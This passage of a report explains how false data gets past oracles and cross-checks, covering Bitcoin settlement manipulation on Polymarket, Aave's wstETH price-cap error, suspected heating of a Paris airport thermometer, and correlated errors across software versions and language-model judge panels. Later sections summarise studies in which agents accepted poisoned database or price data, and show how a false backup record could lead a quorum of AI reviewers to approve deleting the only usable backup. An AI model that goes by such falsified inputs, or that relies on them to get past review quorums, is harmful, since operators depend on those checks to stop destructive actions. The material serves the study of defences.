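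- The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the nearly even windows and a tenth in the others. A price change caused by real news would normally last.

The researchers then classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time if the late trading went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. They also identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts that had made \$8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broken even in the rest. Ordinary bettors lost \$7.6 million in the manipulated windows.

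These last figures are weaker evidence than the trading pattern. Real news can also cause heavy late trading and overturn bets, and a group of accounts chosen for its profits will always look successful. An innocent explanation for the trading could be hedging, in which firms that had sold the contract bought or sold Bitcoin to offset their risk. Dai and colleagues reply that a hedger would trade gradually over the five minutes and would have almost nothing to offset once a bet was nearly decided.

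On 7 August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as far as before. The late surge on Binance largely disappeared. Over the 79 days before the change, the study's method identified 921 accounts as manipulators, with profits of \$7.4 million in manipulated windows. The same accounts made \$8,000 in the 79 days after the change.

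Polymarket's change of settlement rule is the most convincing part of the study, because trading on Binance has no reason to depend on that rule unless people with money on the contract were behind the trading. The drop in profits alone would prove little, since past winners often do worse later.

Longer contracts were also safer. The late jump in trading was only about 7% when Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract closed, and it had no detectable effect on the price. In the researchers' model, each extra round of ordinary trading gives the price more chance to move away from its starting point, and the probability that one push can decide the outcome eventually falls to zero.

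Averaging the price over the last minute works well for settling a bet, because the bettors lose almost nothing by it. A lending program has to keep reading the price while loans are open, so the delay caused by averaging hurts it every time the market moves.

### A cap that undervalued good collateral

The token wstETH stands for ETH that its owner has staked, or locked up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. As the rewards build up, the value of each wstETH slowly rises, and in March 2026 it was about 1.228 ETH. This rate should never jump, which allows a different protection: Aave limits how fast the reported rate can rise. Without this limit, someone who inflated the rate could borrow against value that didn't exist.

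The cap starts from a reference rate $R_0$, recorded at time $t_0$, and adds a fixed allowance for growth:

$$R_{\max} = R_0\,[1 + g\,(t - t_0)],$$

where $g$ is the highest permitted growth per year. Aave then uses the reported rate or the cap, whichever is lower. On 10 March 2026 the cap fell below the true rate, and Aave sold the collateral of borrowers whose loans were sound. There was no attacker.

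Chaos Labs, a company that manages risk settings for Aave, ran the software that updates the reference. Its *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how the reference stopped matching its date. The software calculated that the reference should be 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier. But the program on the blockchain allowed the reference to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it could only go from 1.1572 to 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919. The date had no such limit, and the software set it to seven days earlier as planned.

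| Settings | Reference rate | Date of the reference | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | More than a year earlier | Above the true rate |
| Intended | 1.2282 | Seven days earlier | About 1.230 |
| Actual | 1.1919 | Seven days earlier | 1.1939 |

The old reference was even lower than the new one, but its date was more than a year old, so permitted growth had kept the cap above the true rate. The update raised the reference only part of the way to the true rate and removed nearly all of that growth, which left the cap about 2.85% too low. The figures imply that $g$ was roughly 9% a year. At that rate, a reference of 1.1919 would have needed a date about four months back for the cap to match the true rate.

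An error of 2.85% can be enough to trigger a sale. Suppose a borrower has deposited 100 wstETH and owes 115 ETH, and assume a threshold of 95%. At the true rate and at the capped rate, the health factor is

$$\frac{100 \times 1.228 \times 0.95}{115} = 1.014, \qquad \frac{100 \times 1.194 \times 0.95}{115} = 0.986.$$

The false rate lets anyone force a sale of the collateral, even though the loan is safe at the true rate and neither the collateral nor the debt has changed.

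Margins this thin were possible because Aave's E-Mode setting allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. This works well for wstETH and ETH as long as the rate between them is correct. The false rate exposed every such loan with a health factor below 1.0288 to liquidation. Liquidators forced sales on 34 accounts, which lost about 10,938 wstETH, worth some \$26 million.

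In the example, a liquidator who repaid 100 ETH of the debt would receive 83.75 wstETH at the false rate. At the true rate, that is worth about 102.85 ETH, a gain of about 2.85 ETH before the bonus. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, puts the borrowers' total loss from the undervaluation at about 383 ETH, plus about 130 ETH in bonuses they paid.

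TokenLogic, which also works for Aave, proposed on 11 March that Aave's treasury refund the borrowers in full, with 513.19 ETH. A company that assembles Ethereum's blocks of transactions had already returned 141.60 ETH, Aave had kept 13.32 ETH in fees, and one of the traders involved later gave back 41.62 ETH. The treasury's net cost was 316.94 ETH.

One participant in Aave's forum supported the refund but wanted the company responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that the company would otherwise have no financial reason to test its software properly. When asked about this, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but still expected the treasury to cover the shortfall.

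### Checks that could have stopped the update

The true rate, which could have exposed the error, was on the blockchain the whole time, and Aave's program had been using it until the cap overrode it. The cap acted as a gate that falsely rejected a true report, and the program made this worse by treating the cap as the real rate. If a gate refuses a valve command in the heated building, the valve stays where it is. Aave had no such neutral state, because calculating $h$ always requires a price.

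The *Post-Mortem* (2026) by LlamaRisk, another company that advises Aave, points out that the failure was entirely predictable. Testing the update on a copy of the blockchain, or just comparing the new cap with the current rate, would have revealed the problem. The update was also the first from a newly deployed "Risk Agent". The published accounts describe ordinary automation that follows a formula, with no sign of an AI model.

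According to Rekt, another program carried out the update one block later, with no human review. Rekt also repeats a report that the software had produced a similar mismatch a month before, but it wasn't yet connected, so nothing happened. If that is right, a routine check of its output would have prevented the sales. The only sources for the report are an anonymous article and one outside observer.

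Chaos Labs describes the case as narrow. The wstETH rate normally changes by only 0.06–0.08% a week, so a 3% limit would never matter if someone updated the reference regularly. A 6.1% increase became necessary only after more than a year of neglect. That is true, but the limit was fixed and public, and software that writes to the program should have handled the case in which the limit applies. The cap guarded against an inflated rate, and the 3% rule guarded against an attacker who had taken over an operator's account. Each limit was sensible in itself, but nobody had tested how they worked together.

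The company now plans to compare each proposed cap with the current rate, and to choose a date that fits the reference when the full increase isn't possible. It was more doubtful about a forum suggestion to pause forced sales whenever the price drops abnormally. The cap has to be able to sit below the reported rate to stop manipulation. If an attacker inflated the reported rate to 1.30, a cap of 1.23 would correctly be about 5% lower. A rule that paused sales because of this gap would let the attacker pause them at will.

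However, the two situations can be told apart by which rate changes. During such an attack, the reported rate jumps while the rate Aave uses barely moves. On 10 March, the reported rate was steady, and the rate Aave used fell just after a settings change. Checking settings changes would therefore have caught the error without interfering with the cap.

Errors in settings have affected other lending programs too. Rekt reports that in February 2026 a program called Moonwell briefly valued a token worth about \$2,200 at \$1.12, leaving it with nearly \$1.78 million in debts it couldn't recover. The token represents staked ETH, so the program had probably used its value in ETH as its value in dollars. Checking against almost any public price would have revealed an error that large.

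LlamaRisk asked for the right to approve such updates before they take effect. It has an interest in the outcome because Aave partly funds it, but its complaint is reasonable, since outsiders can see what reaches the blockchain and can't inspect the private software that calculates it. Approval by a second company would take time, and price feeds must update quickly in a falling market. But the wstETH reference rate usually changes by about 0.01% a day, so delaying this update by a day for someone to check it would have done almost no harm.

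## The Paris airport thermometer: tampering at the oracle's own source

Aave's false price came from a settings update, while the instruments and markets behind it were working properly. In Paris in April 2026, the problem seems to have started at the instrument itself, a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station. The betting site Polymarket used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Settlement followed a written rule and involved no AI model.

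### Two warm evenings

On 6 April the temperature at the airport averaged about 18 °C in the afternoon. Around 7 p.m. the reading suddenly rose to 22 °C and then fell back, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature reading on 15 April reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall as usual. It then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, and the humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

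The humidity reading is consistent with the temperature reading. Warming air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about 27%, for instance from 60% to 44%. If someone warmed the air around the station, both instruments measured the same warm air, so their readings fit together. A fault in the thermometer alone would probably have left the humidity reading unchanged.

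The reading would also have passed a check for impossible values. Météo-France's data sheet for the station, the *Fiche climatologique* on data.gouv.fr, gives an average April maximum of 15.8 °C and a record of 28.6 °C, so 22 °C is warm but normal for April.

### Why reports of the winnings differ

Polymarket offers a separate yes-or-no contract on each whole degree, and a winning share pays \$1. A false maximum of 22 °C therefore pays everyone who bet on 22 °C and everyone who bet against 18 °C. Reporters focused on different accounts and described the same bets differently.

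DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* covers bets by two accounts, and NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) follows the account that made the best-known bet. The largest sum appears in the Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*, a Guardian report.

| Day | Stake | Reported result | Bet, as described | Source |
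|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | \$735 | Won nearly \$14,000 | Highest temperature of 21 °C | DL News |
| 6 April, same account | Not given | Won \$2,200 | Highest temperature not 18 °C | DL News |
| 15 April | \$119 | Profit of \$21,398 | Above about 18 °C | NPR |
| 15 April | \$500 | Received over \$3,000 | Highest temperature of 22 °C | DL News |
| 15 April, three accounts | Not given | Made over \$280,000 | Would reach 19 °C | Irish Examiner |

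Some descriptions of the bets conflict. Kennedy and colleagues say the 6 April winner bet on 22 °C instead of 21 °C, but only one exact degree can win. The \$119 bet was against 18 °C according to Insurance Journal, but on 22 °C according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). The accounts linked to the \$280,000 probably bet against lower temperatures, because a bet on exactly 19 °C would have lost at 22 °C.

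Other reports combined separate wins. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that one unknown user made about \$34,000, the sum of the \$14,000 and \$20,000 that Kennedy and colleagues report for the two days. Euronews (2026) says a user made almost €30,000 on 6 April alone, which was about the same \$34,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Euronews also dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket changed stations.

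The \$119 bet paid about 180 times its stake, so the shares cost roughly half a cent each. Other traders thought that outcome almost impossible, presumably because the day's real peak had passed. This would explain why both spikes came in the evening, when a bet on a higher maximum is cheapest.

Winning doesn't prove tampering, since anyone watching the station's live data could have bought shares just after the spike. Traders bet about \$1.4 million on the two days' temperatures. Each day's total was more than double the usual amount for April, but traders may have placed some of those bets after the spike too.

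### What Météo-France found, and what is rumour

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data processing system. It cited "physical findings" on one instrument as well as the sensor data, but it hasn't said publicly what those findings were.

*Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator ANJ, reports that the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to France's office for combating cybercrime. In July, the regulator still described the tampering as a possibility. Neither its statement nor Polymarket's (2026) reply of 22 July mentions an arrest or a charge, though the reply does mention a dialogue with the cybercrime unit.

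The claim that someone used a hairdryer is a rumour from online forums, where others suggested a lighter and users shared an AI-generated picture of a man heating a weather station. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, told DL News that a portable heat source could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving "any obvious trace". That makes the rumour physically plausible, but the rumour fits a little awkwardly with the agency's physical findings, which suggest that whoever did it may have touched or moved something.

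### Why the contract accepted the reading

According to the terms shown on Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's contracts, the result for 6 April was the highest temperature "recorded at the Charles de Gaulle Airport Station", in whole degrees, as shown on the weather website Wunderground. Once the day's data was final, later revisions did not count.

The contract paid out correctly under those terms, because the station did record the high value. Like the manipulated token price at Mango Markets, the reading was authentic and would have passed any check on its signature or on the website that displayed it. Wunderground also showed the reading, but it relied on the same thermometer.

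Using the daily maximum also helped the attacker, because a single extreme value can decide it. A reading that is 5 °C too high for 12 minutes raises the day's average by only 0.04 °C and the hour's average by 1 °C, but it can raise the maximum by several degrees. If the contract had used the highest hourly average, a spike of that length on 15 April would have lifted the evening figure from about 16.9 °C to 17.9 °C, still below the afternoon peak, and the attacker would have had to stay at the station much longer. Polymarket made a similar change in August, when it began settling its Bitcoin contract on an average price.

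Lowering the recorded maximum is much harder, because the attacker would have to keep the thermometer cool through the whole warm part of the day.

### What nearby stations would have caught

People noticed the spikes by comparing the station's readings with those of nearby stations, which the contract didn't require. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes to Météo-France. NPR reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the rise on 15 April. Hallali described a jump at a single station, "absent from every neighbouring observation".

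The comparison could have been a rule. Let $T$ be the reading at the named station, $m$ the median of several nearby stations and $d$ the usual difference between them. The operator would hold the payout if

$$|T - (m + d)| > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold such as 3 °C. If the nearby stations had a median of 17 °C on the evening of 15 April and normally matched the airport, the gap would have been 4.9 °C. Coordinates from Météo-France's data sheet and from Infoclimat put the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, only about 9 km away. To fool the median, the attacker would have had to heat more than half of the stations at the same time.

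The rule would also hold some true readings. A shower can cool the neighbouring stations while the airport stays in the sun. More rarely, sinking air from a dying thunderstorm warms one place by several degrees within minutes, often at night, and the humidity falls as it did on 15 April. Such a heat burst usually brings strong gusts, so the wind record would help distinguish it from a heater.

These false rejections are tolerable in weather betting because payouts can wait. The operator could hold the payout and ask Météo-France to inspect the station. Automatically replacing the reading with the median from neighbouring stations would be a mistake, since it would erase real local differences in weather.

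The comparison would miss smaller changes. If the true maximum is just below the point where it rounds up to the next degree, adding a few tenths of a degree is enough to change the winner, and stations a few kilometres apart often differ by more than that. But such a bet is usually close to even, so the attacker can only about double the stake. A profit of \$21,398 would then require a stake of about \$21,000 instead of \$119, and in a small market an order that size would push up the price. The comparison therefore stops only the cheapest and most profitable kind of tampering.

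Some of the nearby stations should also belong to someone other than Météo-France, in case an intruder alters the data in its network.

### How bets can make a thermometer less reliable

Weather stations "are designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference", Hallali told DL News. This design is sensible for most stations, because nobody gains anything by heating the thermometer. A long record of accurate readings from such a station shows that the instrument works, but it is little evidence that the readings will stay accurate once a false one is worth \$20,000.

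Suppose that an attacker spends $C$ on the bet and the equipment and receives a payout $G$ if undetected. With probability $q$ the police catch the attacker, who then loses the payout and suffers a penalty worth $F$. The attack is profitable on average when

$$(1-q)\,G > C + qF.$$

If $C$ is \$200 and $F$ is \$50,000, an attack with a payout of \$500 is worthwhile only if the risk of being caught is below 0.6%. With the same thermometer but different bets, that limit rises to 28% for a payout of \$20,000 and 80% for \$200,000.

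Météo-France had no say in whether Polymarket used its station. Traders set $G$, while the agency has to pay for any fence, camera or spare sensor that would raise $C$ or $q$. *Prediction market platforms*, published by the regulator ANJ, makes the general point that someone who can both bet on an event and influence it has a financial incentive to cause it.

People can also serve as oracles, and they face similar pressure when money is at stake. The Irish Examiner reports that bettors threatened an Israeli journalist over a report of a missile hit near Jerusalem, because nearly \$1 million depended on whether Iran would strike Israel that day.

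According to Hallali, pilots and air traffic controllers also use the Paris station's data for takeoffs and landings, to choose runways and to space aircraft, and an error can be dangerous. A reading that is too high should at least make takeoff calculations more cautious, since warm air gives less lift, but one that is too low would be worse. Hallali noticed the anomaly so quickly because clients at the airport hold insurance policies that pay out automatically under set weather conditions, and false readings could also trigger those payouts.

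More decisions may soon depend on weather bets. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied five years of bets on Kalshi, a US exchange. After the first hour of trading, the forecast implied by the bets had an error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. Crosier argues that electricity companies, among others, should use such forecasts in their decisions, since one extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot day can raise a city's electricity demand by hundreds of megawatts.

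The accuracy is an advantage, but traders make money by predicting the official reading. If they expected someone to heat the thermometer, they would bet on a reading above the temperature they actually expected. A power company that used those bets as a weather forecast could then prepare for demand that never came.

### A new station, a blocked website and a new data supplier

Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to Le Bourget from 19 April. The terms in Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* still rely on a single station, with readings taken from Wunderground. Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* shows the same arrangement in August. By then the terms also specified which of two figures on the website would count if they differed, which settles disputes about the display but not about the thermometer. The move took the bets away from an instrument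 under suspicion, but unless the new station, 9 km away, is better guarded, an attacker could tamper with it too.

Polymarket neither cancelled the April contracts nor refunded the bets, according to the Irish Examiner. This left the profits with anyone who had tampered with the station, and the losses with people who had judged the weather correctly. There is a case for the decision, since the terms were public and a site that reopened results would face a dispute after every surprising one. But a short delay before payment, with a published rule for suspicious readings, would have kept the terms predictable without rewarding the attack.

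On 16 July the ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website. Kar-Gupta (2026), in *France blocks access to Polymarket website*, reports concerns about heavy gambling losses and bets open to manipulation. In its own statement, the ANJ bases the order mainly on the advertising of illegal gambling. Polymarket had blocked trading from France since November 2024, but users got around the block, and the homepage still showed live odds to about 205,000 visitors in June. The regulator also cites the weather bets as an example of apparent rigging and complains that the site did not verify users' identities.

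Polymarket said the order hit people who came only for information, and that it would challenge the order. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reported the challenge in August, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket's Going All In on a Huge European Bet* (2026) suggests the block was still in place in early October.

The block does little to protect the thermometer, because a person near the runway can work with a bettor in any country. Identity checks would protect it better, even if some attackers would bet through friends. The trader who made \$21,398 deleted the account afterwards, and a verified name would have given investigators a lead.

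Kalshi chose a different data supplier. Under an agreement announced on 27 August, it will use data from The Weather Company to verify the results of some weather bets, as Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*. Weather and climate trading is on course for \$1.1 billion a year. People have very little control over the weather, which Gil says makes insider trading harder, but they have much more control over a thermometer.

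The agreement will help if The Weather Company compares several stations before it confirms a result. If the company only passes on one airport's reading, the agreement adds a well-known name but no independent source. The company also owns Wunderground, the website where Polymarket read the Paris temperature.

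## What the cases share, and when a cross-check can work

In each of the seven cases, the check either used the same corrupted data as the false report or covered too little to expose it.

| Case | What was false | What the check shared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Meter readings | The residual test compared the same meters with one another | Consistent false readings passed, however large the error |
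| Solar export limits | Reports from solar systems | The gate used the agent's state estimate | The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests |
| Traffic signals | A car's position | The controller compared the reported position only with its own map | One false car raised total delay by 68% on average |
| Coding agents | Entries in a code database | The agent's only tool read that database | Models accepted the false entry in 269 of 270 trials |
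| Trading agents | Share prices and social media posts | Both came through one server | The agent spent 78% of its cash at false prices |
| Crypto lending | The market price of a token | Every price source recorded the same manipulated trades | A trader borrowed about \$110 million |
| Paris thermometer | Probably the air around the station | The website took its figure from the same thermometer | Bets paid out on the suspect maximum |

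Data from sources the attacker hadn't reached, such as smart meters, source code or weather stations a few kilometres away, would often have exposed these reports as false. More copies of the same data would not have exposed any of them. How many separate sources an operator needs depends on how many the attacker could also corrupt, and on whether the uncorrupted ones tend to have the same errors.

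### How many false sources a count can survive

A median, such as the one that combines prices in a crypto oracle, stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of all readings are false. An attacker can still move the median within that range. If three honest thermometers in a room read 20.8, 21.0 and 21.3 °C, two false readings of 17 °C lower the median from 21.0 to 20.8 °C.

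A median only works for sensors that measure the same thing. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the idea to sensors that measure different parts of one system, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The system follows

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + e_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $A$ describes how the state changes and $C$ describes what the sensors measure. The attacker's false data, $e_k$, is zero at every honest sensor. A resilient estimator looks for the sequence of states that contradicts the fewest sensors.

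An estimator can recover the true state despite any $q$ false sensors if any two different starting states would give different readings on more than $2q$ sensors over the observation period. If only $2q$ sensors could tell two states apart, an attacker could falsify half of them, and both states would then fit the readings equally well. The system must therefore have more than $2q$ sensors in total, so the method fails once half or more of them are false.

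Many systems fail well before that. In the 300-bus grid, some voltage angles affected only four of the 1,122 meter readings. If two of those four readings are false, there is no majority to identify the correct ones, and if all four are false, the false data can't be detected.

It is a harder problem when no trusted computer collects the readings and the participants have to agree among themselves, because a dishonest participant can then tell each of the others something different. Suppose controller A tells B that the room is at 21 °C and tells C that it is at 17 °C. When B passes on what it heard, C has two conflicting accounts and can't tell whether A or B is lying. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that $n$ participants can be sure of agreeing despite $f$ dishonest ones only if

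$$n \geq 3f + 1,$$

a condition that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language models. More than two thirds of the participants must therefore be honest. Signatures remove this particular difficulty, since B could show C the signed message from A that contradicts what A told C.

| Method | Limit on false sources | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | A trusted computer receives every reading, and the honest sensors measure the same quantity |
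| Resilient state estimate | Fewer than half, and often far fewer | The operator knows $A$ and $C$, noise is small, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout |
| Agreement without signatures | Fewer than one third | Everyone can reach everyone else, messages arrive within a known time, and receivers know who sent them |

All three limits also assume that an attacker can't add votes by inventing participants, as happened with phantom drivers on Waze. Agreement among honest participants means only that they settle on the same value. If they all read the same falsified thermometer, they will agree on its false reading of 17 °C.

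Detecting a false report requires fewer uncompromised sensors than correcting it. One uncompromised thermometer among five is enough to create a disagreement, but the controller can't tell from the readings alone which one is correct.

### When honest sources make the same mistakes

Suppose two checks each accept a false report 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it 0.25% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the general case. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors,

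$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate for independent errors. At a correlation of 1 it gives 5%, and the second check adds nothing. An attacker can make both checks fail together by corrupting a source they share, even if their everyday mistakes have a low correlation.

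Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

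Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had independently made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university is unlikely to explain them.

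The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that for programs that must almost never fail, no practical experiment could establish that separate versions fail independently.

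Cost used to limit the method, because five versions cost about five times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. Language models have also made extra reviewers cheap, but those reviewers' errors are correlated too.

### Nine language models, about two votes

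Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. On average, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of $n$ models is worth is then

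$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

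People disagreed strongly on a third of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority opinions. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on three other sets of questions, including one where it was right 89% of the time.

The models Kohli used, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, but the errors of more capable models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

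Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The term $p_1p_2$, which depends only on how often each model is wrong, accounted for about half of the joint errors. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different developer.

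The same study describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Both models evaluate a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't detect errors that are consistent across the two claims, which false data tends to produce. For example, a model that relies on a false database entry will accept the claim that the sanitiser exists and reject the claim that it doesn't.

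### Can a quorum of AI agents verify a fact?

Some designs let an action go ahead only if enough AI agents approve it. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a panel of language models reviews each change that an agent proposes to a company's cloud computers. The panel has two, four or seven models, with more for riskier changes. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles can veto a change. A conventional program verifies the signed votes and counts them.

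The mixed panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes and refused 3.1% of safe ones. A single model reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel of identical models approved 21.0%. The identical panel used a small, fast model, which may explain part of the gap. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors were fully correlated, the mixed panel's rate rose to 8.4%.

These results look much better than Kohli's, probably because the panels follow a different rule. A lone reviewer who notices the danger would be outvoted under majority rule but can block the change with a veto. The reviewers also have different roles, which lead them to look for different dangers. The evidence is still limited, since the 500 test cases came from templates and the researchers wrote the rules for judging which changes were safe.

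The panel is vulnerable because its reviewers have no network access and rely on a trusted program to collect the facts about the system. In one test case, the panel reviews a proposal to delete files from a disk that holds the only usable backup. The reviewers can see that no other usable backup exists and should refuse. If an attacker had added a false record of a second backup, seven careful reviewers could all approve the deletion.

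He and Yu list false evidence as a threat, but each change in their tests was judged against the facts supplied, so the 0.3% figure doesn't cover cases where those facts are false. Tao and Yin's agents did no better when they checked corrupted data a second time, and a panel would probably do no better either.

A quorum is therefore a reasonable way to catch errors of judgement, but a poor way to verify a shared fact. For that, the agents need different sources. One could read the smart meters while another reads the solar reports. But then the protection comes from the meters, and a conventional program that read both sources would provide it too.

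Summaries can also make one source look like several. Ghosh and Mittal warn of misinformation that spreads as language models rewrite one another's messages. If three agents summarise one false report in their own words, a fourth may mistake the summaries for three separate observations.

Agents that negotiate directly often fail to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

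The two models in that study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, were small, and stronger ones may do better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also reports failures in groups that met the two-thirds condition. The mathematical guarantee applies to participants that follow a fixed procedure, and a language model might not follow one.

It seems safer to let the models judge and a conventional program count, but the counting rule still affects accuracy. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, report an accuracy of 71% when evaluators scored all the proposed answers, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on one agent's proposal and 50% for a simple majority. The comparison is rough because they assumed which answer each vote would select instead of running the votes.

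### Facts that no instrument can read

Some reports have no outside source to check against. A battery owner can tell a grid operator that supplying a unit of energy costs €50 when it costs €30, because the battery's wear and the owner's plans are private. A driver's intended route is also private, at least until the car turns. An operator can't verify such statements when they are made, but can sometimes make lying unprofitable.

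For private costs, one method is an auction in which the supplier with the lowest offer wins and is paid the second-lowest offer. If the owner's true cost is €30 and the only rival asks for €45, an owner who honestly asks for €30 wins, is paid €45 and earns €15. Asking for €40 brings the same payment, and asking for €50 loses the sale. The owner gains nothing by exaggerating, because the offer affects whether they win but not how much they are paid. For intentions, the operator can demand a deposit and keep it if the person later does something other than what they declared.

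Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, suits facts that several people have experienced but no instrument records. It pays each person according to how their answer compares with someone else's.

Suppose the heating controller asks two people in the same office whether they feel cold. Typically, 20% of people in the building do. The chance that one of the two feels cold is 40% if the other also feels cold, and 15% if the other feels fine.

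Paying €1 for matching answers would fail. Someone who feels cold expects the colleague to say "fine" 60% of the time, so saying "fine" pays better than the truth. The controller can correct this by paying more for agreement on a rare answer, in proportion to one divided by how common the answer is. Agreement on "cold" then pays €1/0.2, or €5, and agreement on "fine" pays €1/0.8, or €1.25. If the colleague answers honestly, the expected payments are:

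| | Says "cold" | Says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Feels cold | 0.40 × €5 = €2.00 | 0.60 × €1.25 = €0.75 |
| Feels fine | 0.15 × €5 = €0.75 | 0.85 × €1.25 = €1.06 |

The honest answer now has the highest payoff in both rows, even though the controller never measures how anyone feels. The method works because one person feeling cold is evidence about how their colleague feels, so it can't reveal a cost that is unrelated to anyone else's.

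Collusion easily defeats it. If both people always say "cold", they always match and receive €5 each, while honest people receive €1.25 on average. They don't need an explicit agreement, since anyone who expects the colleague to say "cold" earns the most by saying it too.

The controller could instead pay €1 when two answers about the same room match and subtract €1 when two answers about different rooms match. People who always say "cold" then earn nothing, while honest people earn an average of 8 cents. But two colluders who say "cold" for even-numbered rooms and "fine" for odd-numbered ones always match on the same room and match only half the time on different rooms, so they earn an average of 50 cents.

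Language models could end up in a similar position without colluding. If they all react the same way to a question's wording, their answers will match for reasons unrelated to the truth, and the payments will reward the match. The payments also don't deter an attacker who would gain more from a false answer than the few euros at stake.

### What to do when sources disagree

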